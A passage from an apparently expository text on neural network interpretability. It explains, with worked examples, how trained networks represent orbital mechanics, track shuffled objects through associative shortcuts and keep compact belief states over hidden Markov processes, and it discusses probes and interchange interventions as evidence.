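These changes were not enough to make the network represent forces. Which quantities it represented depended on the context length, the number of past positions the network could see. Newton's law requires only two positions, because the current position gives the pull and the step from the previous position gives the velocity. Liu and colleagues trained networks on single planets around a fixed star and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities: first, the strength and direction of the force,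 and second, the ellipse's long and short half-axes and its Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. This vector points from the star to the planet's closest approach, has a length proportional to the eccentricity (how elongated the ellipse is) and stays constant along the orbit (lecture notes, *The School on Gravity*, 2026).

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
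| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate scores. Liu and colleagues call the network given two positions Newtonian and the one given a hundred Keplerian. The Keplerian network also made better long-range predictions, so the less causal description was more useful for the task.

### One orbit, predicted both ways

To see why, let GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, be 1 and the time between observations be 0.2, as in the data of Liu and colleagues. The star is at the origin, and the planet is at (1, 0) with velocity (0, 1.2).

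The force per unit of the planet's mass has strength 1/r² and points towards the star, so here it is (−1, 0). An approximate rule for the next position is:

next = 2 × current − previous + 0.04 × force

where 0.04 is the square of the time step. The previous position was (0.9802, −0.2384), so the rule gives (0.9798, 0.2384). The exact answer is (0.9802, 0.2384).

The other method is to find the ellipse. The energy per unit mass is 1.2²/2 − 1/1 = −0.28, and the semi-major axis, half the length of the ellipse, is 1/(2 × 0.28) = 1.786. The planet is moving at right angles to the line from the star, and faster than a circular orbit requires, so it is at its closest approach. That distance equals the semi-major axis times (1 − eccentricity), which makes the eccentricity 0.44. At an angle φ from the closest approach, the planet's distance is

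r = 1.44 / (1 + 0.44 cos φ)

One orbit takes 2π × 1.786^1.5, or 15.0 units of time. Kepler also found that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which determines where on the ellipse the planet is at any moment. For example, after half an orbit the planet will be at (−2.571, 0), and we can calculate this without working out any of the positions in between.

The two methods agree when the data are perfect and the steps are small enough. The force rule is sensitive to errors in the data because it calculates velocity from the difference between two nearby positions. An error of 0.01 in one position changes the estimated speed by 0.05. Raising the speed from 1.2 to 1.25 would lengthen the orbital period from 15.0 to 21.7 units of time. The ellipse is the same at every step, so a network can average the errors over a hundred positions. Liu and colleagues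 also attribute the better forecasts to robustness against noise.

Fitting an ellipse to a hundred points takes more computation than applying the force rule, so this network did not take a computational shortcut. The substituted variables improve accuracy if the context is long enough to estimate them.

### A push

Suppose something slows the planet to a speed of 1.0 just as it passes (1, 0). The planet has not moved, so the force on it is the same as before. The energy is now 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, the semi-major axis is 1 and the eccentricity is 0. The new orbit is a circle of radius 1 with a period of 6.28 units of time.

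The force rule handles this without any change. Its first prediction after the push is off by 0.04, because the previous position still reflects the old speed. One step later, both positions belong to the new orbit and the error drops to about 0.0001.

After 7.5 units of time, continuing the old ellipse puts the planet at (−2.571, 0), more than three units from its true position at (0.350, 0.937). A network that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions would do better as new observations came in, but positions from before the push would stay in its context for another 99 steps, more than three trips around the circle.

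A push on the planet changes its velocity, which changes the ellipse. Nothing can change the eccentricity without changing the position, the velocity or the star's pull, and the ellipse does not cause the planet's next position. Eccentricity summarizes the planet's position and velocity at any earlier moment, and it stays constant as long as only the star's gravity acts. This makes it an excellent predictor of undisturbed orbits. A network trained only on such orbits cannot discover that eccentricity can change.

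The force rule can also give wrong predictions. GM was 1 in every orbit Liu and colleagues used, so a network could store the star's mass in its weights. If the star lost half its mass, the two-position network would keep applying the old pull. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' solar systems had different masses, so two positions would not have been enough to make a prediction. Liu and colleagues speculate that a mechanistic model is necessary to cope with radically unfamiliar situations, but they did not test their two networks on anything like a push.

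### Reading a score of 0.9

A researcher who probed the hundred-position network only for force would have found an R² of about 0.9, and might well have reported that the network computes gravity, if a little imprecisely. But the network could reach that score without having a variable for force, and the researcher would have missed the quantities that were much easier to decode.

Suppose all the orbits were circles, with radii spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, and a network represented only the planet's position and its direction from the star. The best weighted sum of these two would still predict each component of the force with an R² of 0.89, because planets closer to the star feel a stronger pull. The real data included elongated orbits, so the figure would differ, but a network that never computes a force could still score about 0.9. Similarly, the two-position network could get a high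 ellipse score without computing an ellipse, since two exact positions determine the whole ellipse.

Like sentiment, physical quantities can be read even from untrained networks. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six models with random weights exceeded the threshold its authors had previously used for physical quantities.

The scores of 0.999 and 0.998 are much harder to get by accident, but Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not test whether either network uses the quantities it encodes. An interchange intervention could test this. In the example, if the network uses the activations for the force at (1, 0) to compute the next step, replacing them with those for a force twice as strong should change the predicted x coordinate by −0.04. In the Keplerian network, substituting activations from another ellipse should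 shift the prediction towards that ellipse.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, ran similar tests on other networks that predict physical systems. In one trained on a pendulum, a linear probe read the energy with an R² of 1.00. They then overwrote the activations along the probe's direction with the value from another state. The change in the prediction had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the difference in energy. For a planet-like system, the R² was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02. So a constant of motion can be easy to read from a network's activations without affecting the next prediction.

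This may not carry over to the Keplerian network, because a network needs a constant of motion when it has to predict from noisy positions, but not when it receives the exact current state. Liao and Cao also point out that overwriting a single direction can miss copies of the quantity elsewhere in the activations. It is therefore still unclear whether the Keplerian network uses ellipses to make its predictions.

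A probe for the state can also miss errors in how a model updates that state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), using a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. They gave the controller the exact state but added noise to the model it used to plan ahead. Probes for the state still scored perfectly while the controller's performance fell.

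### Training on a constant of motion

If constants of motion are good for forecasting, training a network to represent one should improve its forecasts. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried this on a network much like the original one, trained on 100,000 single-planet orbits with binned coordinates. They also trained the network to output the planet's angular momentum. For the planet in the example, this is 1.2 per unit of mass before the push and 1.0 after it. The researchers didn't use this extra output when they made forecasts, but the mean squared error over the next 128 steps still fell from 1.08 to 0.14.

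The error also fell in all five pairs of runs in a larger comparison. But in two of five pairs, a network that Christou and colleagues trained on a similar quantity that is not conserved did better than the one trained on angular momentum. Conservation may therefore not be the whole reason for the improvement.

Forces remained difficult to predict. After fine-tuning on 25 examples per orbit, the plain network's predicted force directions had an average cosine of 0.34 with the true ones, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The best of nine variants reached 0.54. It used positions relative to the star and an additional training goal about how its activations change over time. Training on angular momentum, which had greatly improved the forecasts, gave mixed results on forces.

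## Tracking shuffled objects without following each step

A network can skip intermediate states by regrouping the steps, much as the equation for an elliptical orbit lets us calculate a planet's later position without calculating each position in between. A bank balance is the easy case, because the order of the payments does not affect the total.

If someone rearranges three cups several times, the order of the moves matters, so counting how often each move occurred isn't enough to track the cups. But one can still group the moves, because rearrangements are associative, so combining moves one and two and then applying move three gives the same result as applying move one and then the combination of moves two and three. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on such shuffles and found that the models group the moves.

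### One shuffle, two methods

Three objects start in the order ABC and go through four moves.

| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Swap the first and second | BAC |
| 2. Move the last to the front | CBA |
| 3. Swap the second and third | CAB |
| 4. Swap the first and second | ACB |

The sequential method copies the world and applies each move to the order that the previous one left.

The associative method first combines neighbouring moves. Moves 1 and 2 together swap the first and third objects, and moves 3 and 4 together move the last object to the front. Moves 3 and 4 have this effect whatever order the objects are in, so the method can combine them before working out the order they will act on. Combining the two pairs gives a single move that swaps the second and third objects, turning ABC into ACB. The calculation does not use BAC or CAB, although the objects passed through both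 orders.

A transformer has a position for each move, and in every layer a position can draw on earlier ones. If the network has to report the order after every move, the associative method fills the positions like this:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | move 1 | move 2 | move 3 | move 4 |
| After layer 1 | move 1 | moves 1–2 | moves 2–3 | moves 3–4 |
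| After layer 2 | move 1 | moves 1–2 | moves 1–3 | moves 1–4 |

Each layer doubles the number of moves an entry can cover, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. The sequential method needs 99 rounds, one after another, but only 99 combinations in total, compared with 573 for the associative table. The table's only advantage is that it needs less depth, which matters for a transformer because it has few layers and processes all positions at once.

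### Shortcuts to automata

Theorists had described this method before anyone found it in a trained language model. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied processes with a finite number of states, in which the previous state and the current input determine the next state:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. It proves that a transformer can always track shuffled objects with a number of layers proportional to log T, if its activations encode transformations instead of states.

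Some processes need only a fixed number of layers, however long the input. For example, one layer can tell whether a light is on after many flips of a switch by counting the flips and checking whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues showed that a fixed depth is enough for every process built from counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. Shuffles of three objects belong to this class, but shuffles of five do not. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) places the shell game among the hardest cases, which no transformer of fixed depth can track over arbitrary lengths if a standard conjecture in complexity theory (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) holds.

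Liu and colleagues found in experiments that transformers trained in the ordinary way learned shortcuts for many such processes. The shortcuts were brittle and often failed on sequence lengths absent from training.

### Four methods and their signatures

Li and colleagues generated a million 100-move shuffles of three objects, which have 6 possible orders, and another million of five objects, which have 120. They trained on 90% and kept the rest for analysis. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on general text. The model had to give the order of the objects after every move.

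They considered four methods. Besides the sequential and associative ones, there is a parallel method, which handles all lengths within a fixed number of layers and could work only for three objects. The fourth, the parity-associative method, begins with a heuristic. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps of two objects, and the number of swaps for a given rearrangement is either always even or always odd, which is called its parity. In the example, moves 1, 3 and 4 are single swaps and move 2 takes two, so the total is five and the final order must be one of the three with odd parity, BAC, CBA or ACB. A network can find the parity by counting the odd moves, regardless of when they happened. It then needs an associative calculation to choose among the remaining orders.

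To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer to read the current order and its parity. They also used prefix patching, a form of interchange intervention, on pairs of shuffles that differed only in the first move and so ended in different orders. While the model processed the second shuffle, they replaced its activations at one layer, from the first position up to a later position, with activations from the first shuffle. They then measured how far this shifted the answer towards that of the first shuffle.

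In the four-move table, replacing position 1 is enough at the input. After layer 1, the replacement must extend to position 2, because position 4 gets its information about the first move from there. After layer 2, it must include position 4.

| Method | What probes should find | Positions to replace for the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each layer adds one move to the shuffles solved | One more per layer |
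| Parallel | All lengths solved after a fixed number of layers | Only the first until that layer, then all |
| Associative | Each layer doubles the length solved | Twice as many per layer |
| Parity-associative | Parity early for all lengths, the order as in the associative method | Twice as many per layer if the two answers have the same parity, otherwise all once the network has computed parity |

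### Two methods found

The models consistently showed one of two signatures, associative or parity-associative, with both three and five objects. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the examples sometimes produced models that used different methods. Probing and patching always gave the same result for which method a model had learned.

Attention patterns supported the distinction between parity-associative and associative models. In parity-associative models, some attention heads (the components that move information between positions) attended mainly to odd moves. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of shuffle lengths at which this pattern was significant. With three objects, the top score was 90.1% in a parity-associative model and 3.3% in an associative one. With five, the scores were 83.6% and 5.9%.

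Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. A 12-layer network that handles one move per layer can follow only about a dozen moves, and these models had to follow 100, so this result is not very surprising. The absence of the parallel method is more informative, since a transformer could in theory have used it for three objects. They also caution that an algorithm's signatures are necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses it, so the real mechanisms may be messier than the algorithms.

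The signatures also appeared when the moves were written as English instructions, such as "swap positions 2 and 3". Both models tested seemed to use the associative method, and the one pretrained on general text also showed signs of the parity heuristic. When the moves were written as symbols, pretrained models had tended to use the associative method without the parity heuristic.

### Longer shuffles and steering

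Accuracy was perfect up to about the training length of 100 moves and then dropped steeply. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which it fell below 98%. In associative models, accuracy on the parity and on the full order fell below this threshold together. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong. The associative models were generally more accurate on longer shuffles and learned faster.

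In a smaller experiment, five GPT-2 models trained on shuffles of gradually increasing length, and all five mastered 25 moves. At that point, the two that became associative could already handle 50 moves, but the three that became parity-associative could not.

Model size had little influence on which method a network learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly, whether or not they had trained on text before. Pythia models tended towards the associative method after training on text and towards the parity-associative one without it. Preliminary training could steer the outcome:

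- Models that first learned to predict sequences in which certain moves tended to occur together always became associative.
- Models that first learned to predict only the parity became parity-associative. This also converted Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative.
- First predicting random sequences of moves made no difference.

A heuristic learned early can persist in the final method even when a network would do better on long shuffles without it.

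### Changing the order after move three

Suppose a researcher finds that a probe reads the correct order from the network after every move. She concludes that the network follows the shuffle step by step, and tests this by changing the order after move 3. If someone put the real objects back in the order ABC then, move 4 would change it to BAC.

She first edits position 3 after layer 2, where the entry for moves 1–3 gives the order CAB. She replaces that entry with the activations for ABC. The network's output for move 3 changes, but its final answer is still ACB because position 4 does not read that entry.

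She then looks at position 4 after layer 1. The entry there combines moves 3 and 4, which together move the last object to the front. In this task, the same symbol stands for a move and for the order it produces from ABC, so she could easily mistake the entry for the order CAB. CAB is also the true order after move 3, a coincidence that occurs in one shuffle in six. If she replaces the entry with the one for ABC, which as a move means "change nothing", the network combines it with moves 1 and 2 and outputs CBA.

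Neither edit gives BAC. She might conclude from the first that the network doesn't use its record of the order, and from the second that it has learned the wrong rules. Yet this network gives the correct answer for every shuffle of four moves. If she had changed move 3 in the input instead, it would have answered correctly.

Li and colleagues did not try these edits, so the results are inferred from the ideal algorithm. In the published version, they write that associative models track state "not by encoding states, but rather by mapping between states". That is a little too strong, because the model has to report the order after every move, so it must represent the order by the last layer. But it does not compute each order from the previous one, even though each move in the actual shuffle changes the order left by the move before.

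### Objects in boxes

Language models that have not been trained on shuffles may do the same with ordinary text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and a question about one box. They trained linear probes on the model's activations just before its answer. Probes trained to identify which box each mentioned object was in had an accuracy below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. Probes trained to identify whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5.

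The model therefore gathered the facts about one box when the question came, rather than keeping a record of all the boxes. Its layers also did not work through that box's earlier contents in order. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers can often retrieve information instead of tracking it because they can re-examine their whole input. Tang and colleagues suspect that this result differs from the shuffling results because the text names the objects, so the model only has to look them up.

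For removals, the model used a shortcut that ignored the box. It marked the object as removed, which made the object a less likely answer for every box. Erasing this mark from the object's name changed the answer. A probe could also read from the box number whether an object had been removed from that particular box, but erasing this information did not change the answer.

In the original test, each object existed only once, so a model could ignore which box an object was removed from and still answer correctly. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote new cases. When the text said to remove a hat from Box 0 although the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When an object was removed and then put into another box, CodeLlama-13B made errors in 62% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 1%. This mechanism both regroups steps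 and omits the link between a removal and its box.

### Networks that update a state

A recurrent network reads one input at a time and carries forward only a hidden state of fixed size, so it must incorporate each input into that state as it arrives. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, argue that this favours step-by-step solutions. They trained networks to add numbers modulo m, where the total starts again from zero whenever it reaches m. When the only feedback was the final answer, transformers learned just the smallest problems, while recurrent networks learned larger ones from far fewer examples. Training transformers on one sequence length did little to improve their performance on other lengths and sometimes worsened it. Recurrent networks used the same update at every length.

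*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compared architectures on programs with 8 to 256 changes to variables. When the changes included swaps, transformers did not fully learn even the training lengths. Li and colleagues' transformers managed 100 moves, probably because they received the correct order after every move. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, learned the training lengths perfectly. One version kept working up to about ten times those lengths, but another failed on any longer programs, so recurrence alone does not guarantee a general solution.

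The benchmark was also hard for the leading models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They did well when programs only assigned fixed values, but their accuracy fell to chance on swaps and repeated increments once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

The advantage of recurrent networks also depends on what they can observe. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned shuffles into code that sometimes prints the current state. Recurrent networks with linear updates succeeded where transformers failed, but they could do worse than non-linear recurrent networks when some actions were hidden.

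### Writing down each state

A transformer can also work step by step if it writes down each state and reads it back, because every new token passes through all the layers again. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested transformers on adding up to 20 numbers modulo 5. The transformers needed about 1,700 examples to learn the task this way, compared with 2 million when they had to give the running total as soon as they read each number.

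In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined the neurons of networks that write down their states. One task used the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Each state activated its own set of neurons in the late layers. The average score was 0.991, where 1 means that a state always activates the same neurons and shares none with other states.

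Editing a written state changes what these networks write next much as rearranging the actual objects would. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the last written state with a false one, accuracy on the next state fell to 0.017, because the network continued from the false state. False states further back made almost no difference. In the earlier example, writing ABC in place of CAB after move 3 should lead such a network to BAC.

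Training can weaken this behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues added false states to the training data, accuracy after a false state rose to 0.896. The network apparently recovered the true state from activations at an earlier position, so the researcher's edit would have little effect. When the training texts skipped some steps, probes could decode the next three states from the activations simultaneously. The network had learned to combine two or three moves at once.

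Writing down the states also does not ensure that a method works on sequences of any length. The accuracy of a network trained on sequences of up to 20 moves fell from 0.99 at 20 moves to 0.09 at 25 and zero at 30, while a recurrent network's accuracy stayed at 1.00.

A model can track shuffled objects without writing out the full arrangement at each step. One format in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) records only which object left a place and which one arrived. The model works out the final arrangement by counting arrivals and departures, so anyone reading the steps would have to reconstruct the arrangement at any point in between.

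Written reasoning also takes time, since a model that records every state must write a new entry for every move. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li suggests adding layers instead, so that transformers can build deeper trees. With the associative method, each additional layer doubles the number of moves a network can track.

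## Sequence models that keep compact beliefs about hidden states

In the shuffling tasks, the moves fully determine the order of the objects. More often, observations give only clues about the hidden state, as the phone calls did about the alarm. To predict such data well, a network has to track how likely each possible state is. When there are several hidden processes, the number of combined states grows quickly with the number of processes, and treating the processes as independent saves a lot of space, whether or not they are.

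### A belief and its updates

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between a fixed number of states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. The belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the hidden states after the tokens so far, and it contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. (The term is a technical one, and leaves open what would count as a belief in a language model.)

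Many experiments use a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three tokens, a, b and c. In one version, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2.

At first, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a. State A is three times as likely as B or C to emit it, so the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The process then moves again, which changes the probability of A to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.48 and leaves 0.26 for each of the others. If the next token is b, the observer multiplies each probability by the chance that the state emits b:

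0.48 × 0.2 = 0.096, 0.26 × 0.6 = 0.156, 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052

Dividing by their sum, 0.304, gives the new belief, (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

A belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs for all possible token sequences form a fractal pattern in the triangle. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a linear projection of a trained transformer's final activations reproduces this pattern.

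For Mess3, however, any network that predicts well must contain this information. The probability that the next token is a equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the current probability of A, so one can work out the belief from correct predictions. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, such a belief would therefore not count as emergent. How the network computes the belief, and how much space it uses, are more informative.

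### Adding up the clues separately

The exact update is sequential, since each belief depends on the previous one. Attention instead collects information from all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Mess3 and also found a fractal in the activations just after attention, but a different one.

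It closely matched a formula in which every token contributes its own correction, regardless of the other tokens:

estimate = starting probabilities + sum over all tokens of (probabilities given that token alone − starting probabilities)

In the example, the token b alone gives probabilities of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for the current state. The token a alone, now one step old, gives (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). Each token's correction is the difference between its probabilities and the starting ones. Adding both corrections to the starting probabilities gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), close to the exact belief. Each further step back multiplies a token's correction by 0.55, and the network's attention weights decayed at about this rate.

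The formula overcounts evidence when several tokens point to the same state. After a long run of a's, the exact probability of A levels off at 0.82, but the sum reaches 0.93. In another version of Mess3, where the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and emits the matching token with probability 0.85, just two a's in a row would bring the sum for A to 1.29, which is too high to be a probability. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the formula fitted best when the matching token had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually less well outside that range.

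This intermediate pattern omits the links between clues. The layer after attention then corrects most of the resulting error before the network makes a prediction, bringing the pattern close to the exact one. A probe for the exact belief could score well both before and after this correction, because the two patterns often have similar values. A researcher who relied on the probe might conclude that attention performs the full update.

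The formula also explains why transformers with one attention head learned an incomplete version of the beliefs and predicted worse when the process changed state at most steps. In such a process, a token that pointed to A one step ago is now evidence against A. A single head cannot represent this because attention weights cannot be negative. Transformers with two heads succeeded. One head added the evidence from tokens an even number of steps back, and the other subtracted the evidence from tokens an odd number back.

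### Beliefs on a disc

Some processes have no finite list of hidden states, yet are easy to predict. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, introduced one called the Bloch Walk. It has four tokens, and an ideal observer only has to track two numbers, u and v, which both start at zero. With one choice of settings, the probabilities of the next token are:

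| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 + 0.15v |
| 1 | 0.25 − 0.15v |
| 2 | 0.25 + 0.15u |
| 3 | 0.25 − 0.15u |

When token 0 appears, the observer updates both numbers:

new v = (0.15 + 0.25v) / (0.25 + 0.15v), new u = −0.2u / (0.25 + 0.15v)

The rules for the other tokens are the same, except that u and v swap roles or a sign changes. Token 0 therefore moves the belief from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6), and a following token 2 moves it to (0.6, −0.48). Every belief lies inside a disc of radius 1.

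No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate this process exactly. Roughly, this is because beliefs about a finite number of states fill a shape with a finite number of corners, such as a triangle, while a disc has none.

Riechers and colleagues call the process "quantum" because u and v also describe the state of a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, under repeated measurement. No finite quantum system can generate a "post-quantum" process either, such as their Moon process, but a short update rule of the same general kind can. Both labels describe only the arithmetic, not anything physical. The networks were ordinary ones trained on ordinary token sequences, and they can follow such rules because their activations vary continuously.

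(This does not make quantum computers unnecessary. The dimensions required grow exponentially with the number of qubits, and Riechers and colleagues estimate that imitating a circuit large enough to break common encryption would take more neurons than there are atoms in the observable universe.)

They trained transformers and recurrent networks on Mess3, the Bloch Walk and the Moon process, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the ideal beliefs. As a check, they compared how similar each pair of beliefs was in the network and in theory. The R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three processes. When they instead mapped the activations to the beliefs of a classical approximation that remembers only the last three tokens, the R² was only 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process.

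This rules out only one classical approximation. A hidden Markov model with many states could approximate the Bloch Walk closely, and a linear map could then turn its beliefs into nearly the same disc. As with Mess3, the predictions also determine the belief, since v is the difference between the probabilities of tokens 0 and 1, divided by 0.3.

Riechers and colleagues point out that the geometry depends only on the probabilities of the token sequences, not on what produced them. A qubit in a laboratory, a program that multiplies small matrices, and a hidden Markov model large enough to imitate the process almost perfectly would all lead to the same disc. Finding the disc therefore shows how the network summarizes past tokens, but not which of these sources generated them. If the source were the hidden Markov model, the network would have substituted variables, because u and v would predict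 the tokens but neither would stand for any state that model had been in.

### Five processes in one stream

Compact beliefs matter more when there are several hidden processes to track. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk in parallel. At each step, each process emitted a symbol, and the researchers encoded the combination of five symbols as a single token, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. The network saw only these tokens, with nothing to indicate when two of them shared symbols.

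A network could represent its beliefs about these processes jointly or separately. A joint representation covers every combination of states. Each process needs three numbers before normalization, so all five together need 3⁵ = 243, of which 242 can vary freely. A separate representation has two free numbers for each process, or ten in total. If the processes are independent, the separate representation loses no information. The observer can read each process's symbol from the token, update each belief on its own, and multiply the results to get the probability of any combination of states.

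Shai and colleagues measured how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the last layer's activations. By this measure, a joint representation would need 135 directions, and a separate one would need 10. An untrained transformer used about 100. During training the number fell below 10, then rose and settled at 11. The main network had only 120 activations per position in each layer, too few for a full joint representation, but a network with 480 behaved similarly. Small recurrent networks also ended up near 10, and larger ones used somewhat more.

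The beliefs about different processes also occupied mostly different directions. The experimenters varied the symbols of one process while keeping the others fixed, and counted the directions that the activations used. The counts for the five processes added up to 14, and all the processes together used 12, so there was little overlap. The separation was already present in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input.

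The design of the output stage may partly explain this result. For each token, a language model computes a weighted sum of its final activations and exponentiates it, so adding in the activations amounts to multiplying probabilities. Here, the probability of a combined token is the product of five probabilities, one for each process. Separate beliefs are therefore convenient for the output stage, and the measurements come from just before that stage.

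### Noise that links the estimates

To test whether networks tend to keep separate beliefs even when these are inaccurate, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. The noise level, ε, is the probability that a token is replaced. The processes still don't influence each other, but an observer can no longer estimate their states separately without losing information.

To see why, suppose two hidden lamps are each on with probability 0.5. A message reports the state of both, but half the time it is chosen at random from the four possible messages. Now suppose the message says that both are on.

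| | Lamp 2 on | Lamp 2 off |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp 1 on | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Lamp 1 off | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Each lamp is now on with probability 0.75. An observer who keeps only these two numbers would multiply them and get 0.5625 for both lamps being on, but the correct probability is 0.625. The error grows if someone finds lamp 1 off. The message must then have been random, so the probability for lamp 2 should fall to 0.5, but this observer would leave it at 0.75. The observer has omitted the link between the lamps, as in the alarm graph with flipped arrows and no link between burglary and earthquake.

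Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight noise levels from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 directions, within a few hundred training steps. What happened next depended on the noise:

- Up to ε = 0.05, the final result hardly differed from that without noise.
- From ε = 0.1, the networks gradually added directions, and more of them at higher noise levels.
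- Even at ε = 0.5, the spread of variation was closer to that of a separate representation than to that of a joint one.

Shai and colleagues interpret this as an architectural bias towards separate beliefs, even at the cost of accuracy. A simpler explanation may be that training picks up the largest gains first. In the lamp example, the message carries 0.31 nats of information about the pair. The two separate numbers capture 0.26 of them, and the link between the lamps accounts for only the remaining 0.05. A network that learned the most useful directions first would go through the same stages without any bias towards separate beliefs. The early drop below 10 directions fits this explanation, because the network could not have held even the full set of separate beliefs at that point.

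On either interpretation, a network omits links when they are weak or when training ends early. It is less certain that a network with about 10 directions has omitted them entirely, because the measure ignores the last 5% of the variation and a faint direction can still affect the output. Testing the network's predictions would be more direct. In the lamp example, one could give the network an input showing that lamp 1 is off and check whether its estimate for lamp 2 falls to 0.5.

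### Separate subspaces and hidden influence

Five separate subspaces can represent processes that influence each other, so a researcher who finds them would be wrong to conclude that the processes are independent. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues linked the five processes in a chain, in which the symbol from one process selected the rule that the next one followed. Only the first process ran independently. The activations again came to occupy about 10 directions, and a linear map again recovered the belief about each process.

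Keeping a separate belief about each process still loses no information, because the token reveals every symbol. The observer knows which rule each process followed and can update each belief accordingly. The theory therefore predicts 10 dimensions for both the chain and independent processes, so counting dimensions cannot distinguish them. Separate subspaces show that there are several processes to track, but not which ones influence others.

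The influence has to appear in how the network uses its beliefs. One could test for it with an interchange intervention, replacing the activations for the first process with those from another sequence. If the processes are independent, only the predictions for the first symbol should change. In the chain, the predictions for the second symbol should change too, because the first symbol selects the second process's rule. Replacing the activations for the second process should not change the predictions for the first symbol. Shai and colleagues ran regressions and measured variance but did not intervene on activations, so their evidence doesn't settle whether their networks behave this way.

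### One picture, two networks

Shai and colleagues see their results as a reason for "representational optimism". The phrase comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), where it means the hope that good internal representations develop on their own as networks grow. Kumar and colleagues suggest that conventional training instead tends to produce *fractured, entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if disconnected parts of the network handle the same regularity, and entangled if unrelated features share parts of the network, so that changing one disturbs the other.

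Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture, but random initial weights, to reproduce that picture by gradient descent (the usual method, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the error).

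In this case, the process behind the data is known completely, because the evolved network computed every pixel. The trained network produces a nearly identical picture but computes it differently. In the evolved network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and changing a single weight can open the mouth. In the trained network, no layer before the output treats the two sides as symmetric, and changing any one weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. The trained network gives the right answer for every input without representing the variables that generated the data.

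The experiment is limited because each network draws only one picture, and Kumar and colleagues studied just three pictures in this way. Training covered the whole skull, so it did not reward the network for using the similarity between the two sides. The evolved networks may also be an unusual standard for comparison, since people had selected their ancestors over many generations.

The evidence from language models is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. It may have used separate mechanisms for the two kinds of object, but the wrong answers could have other causes, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. In their position paper, Kumar and colleagues do not claim that all networks trained by gradient descent are fractured.

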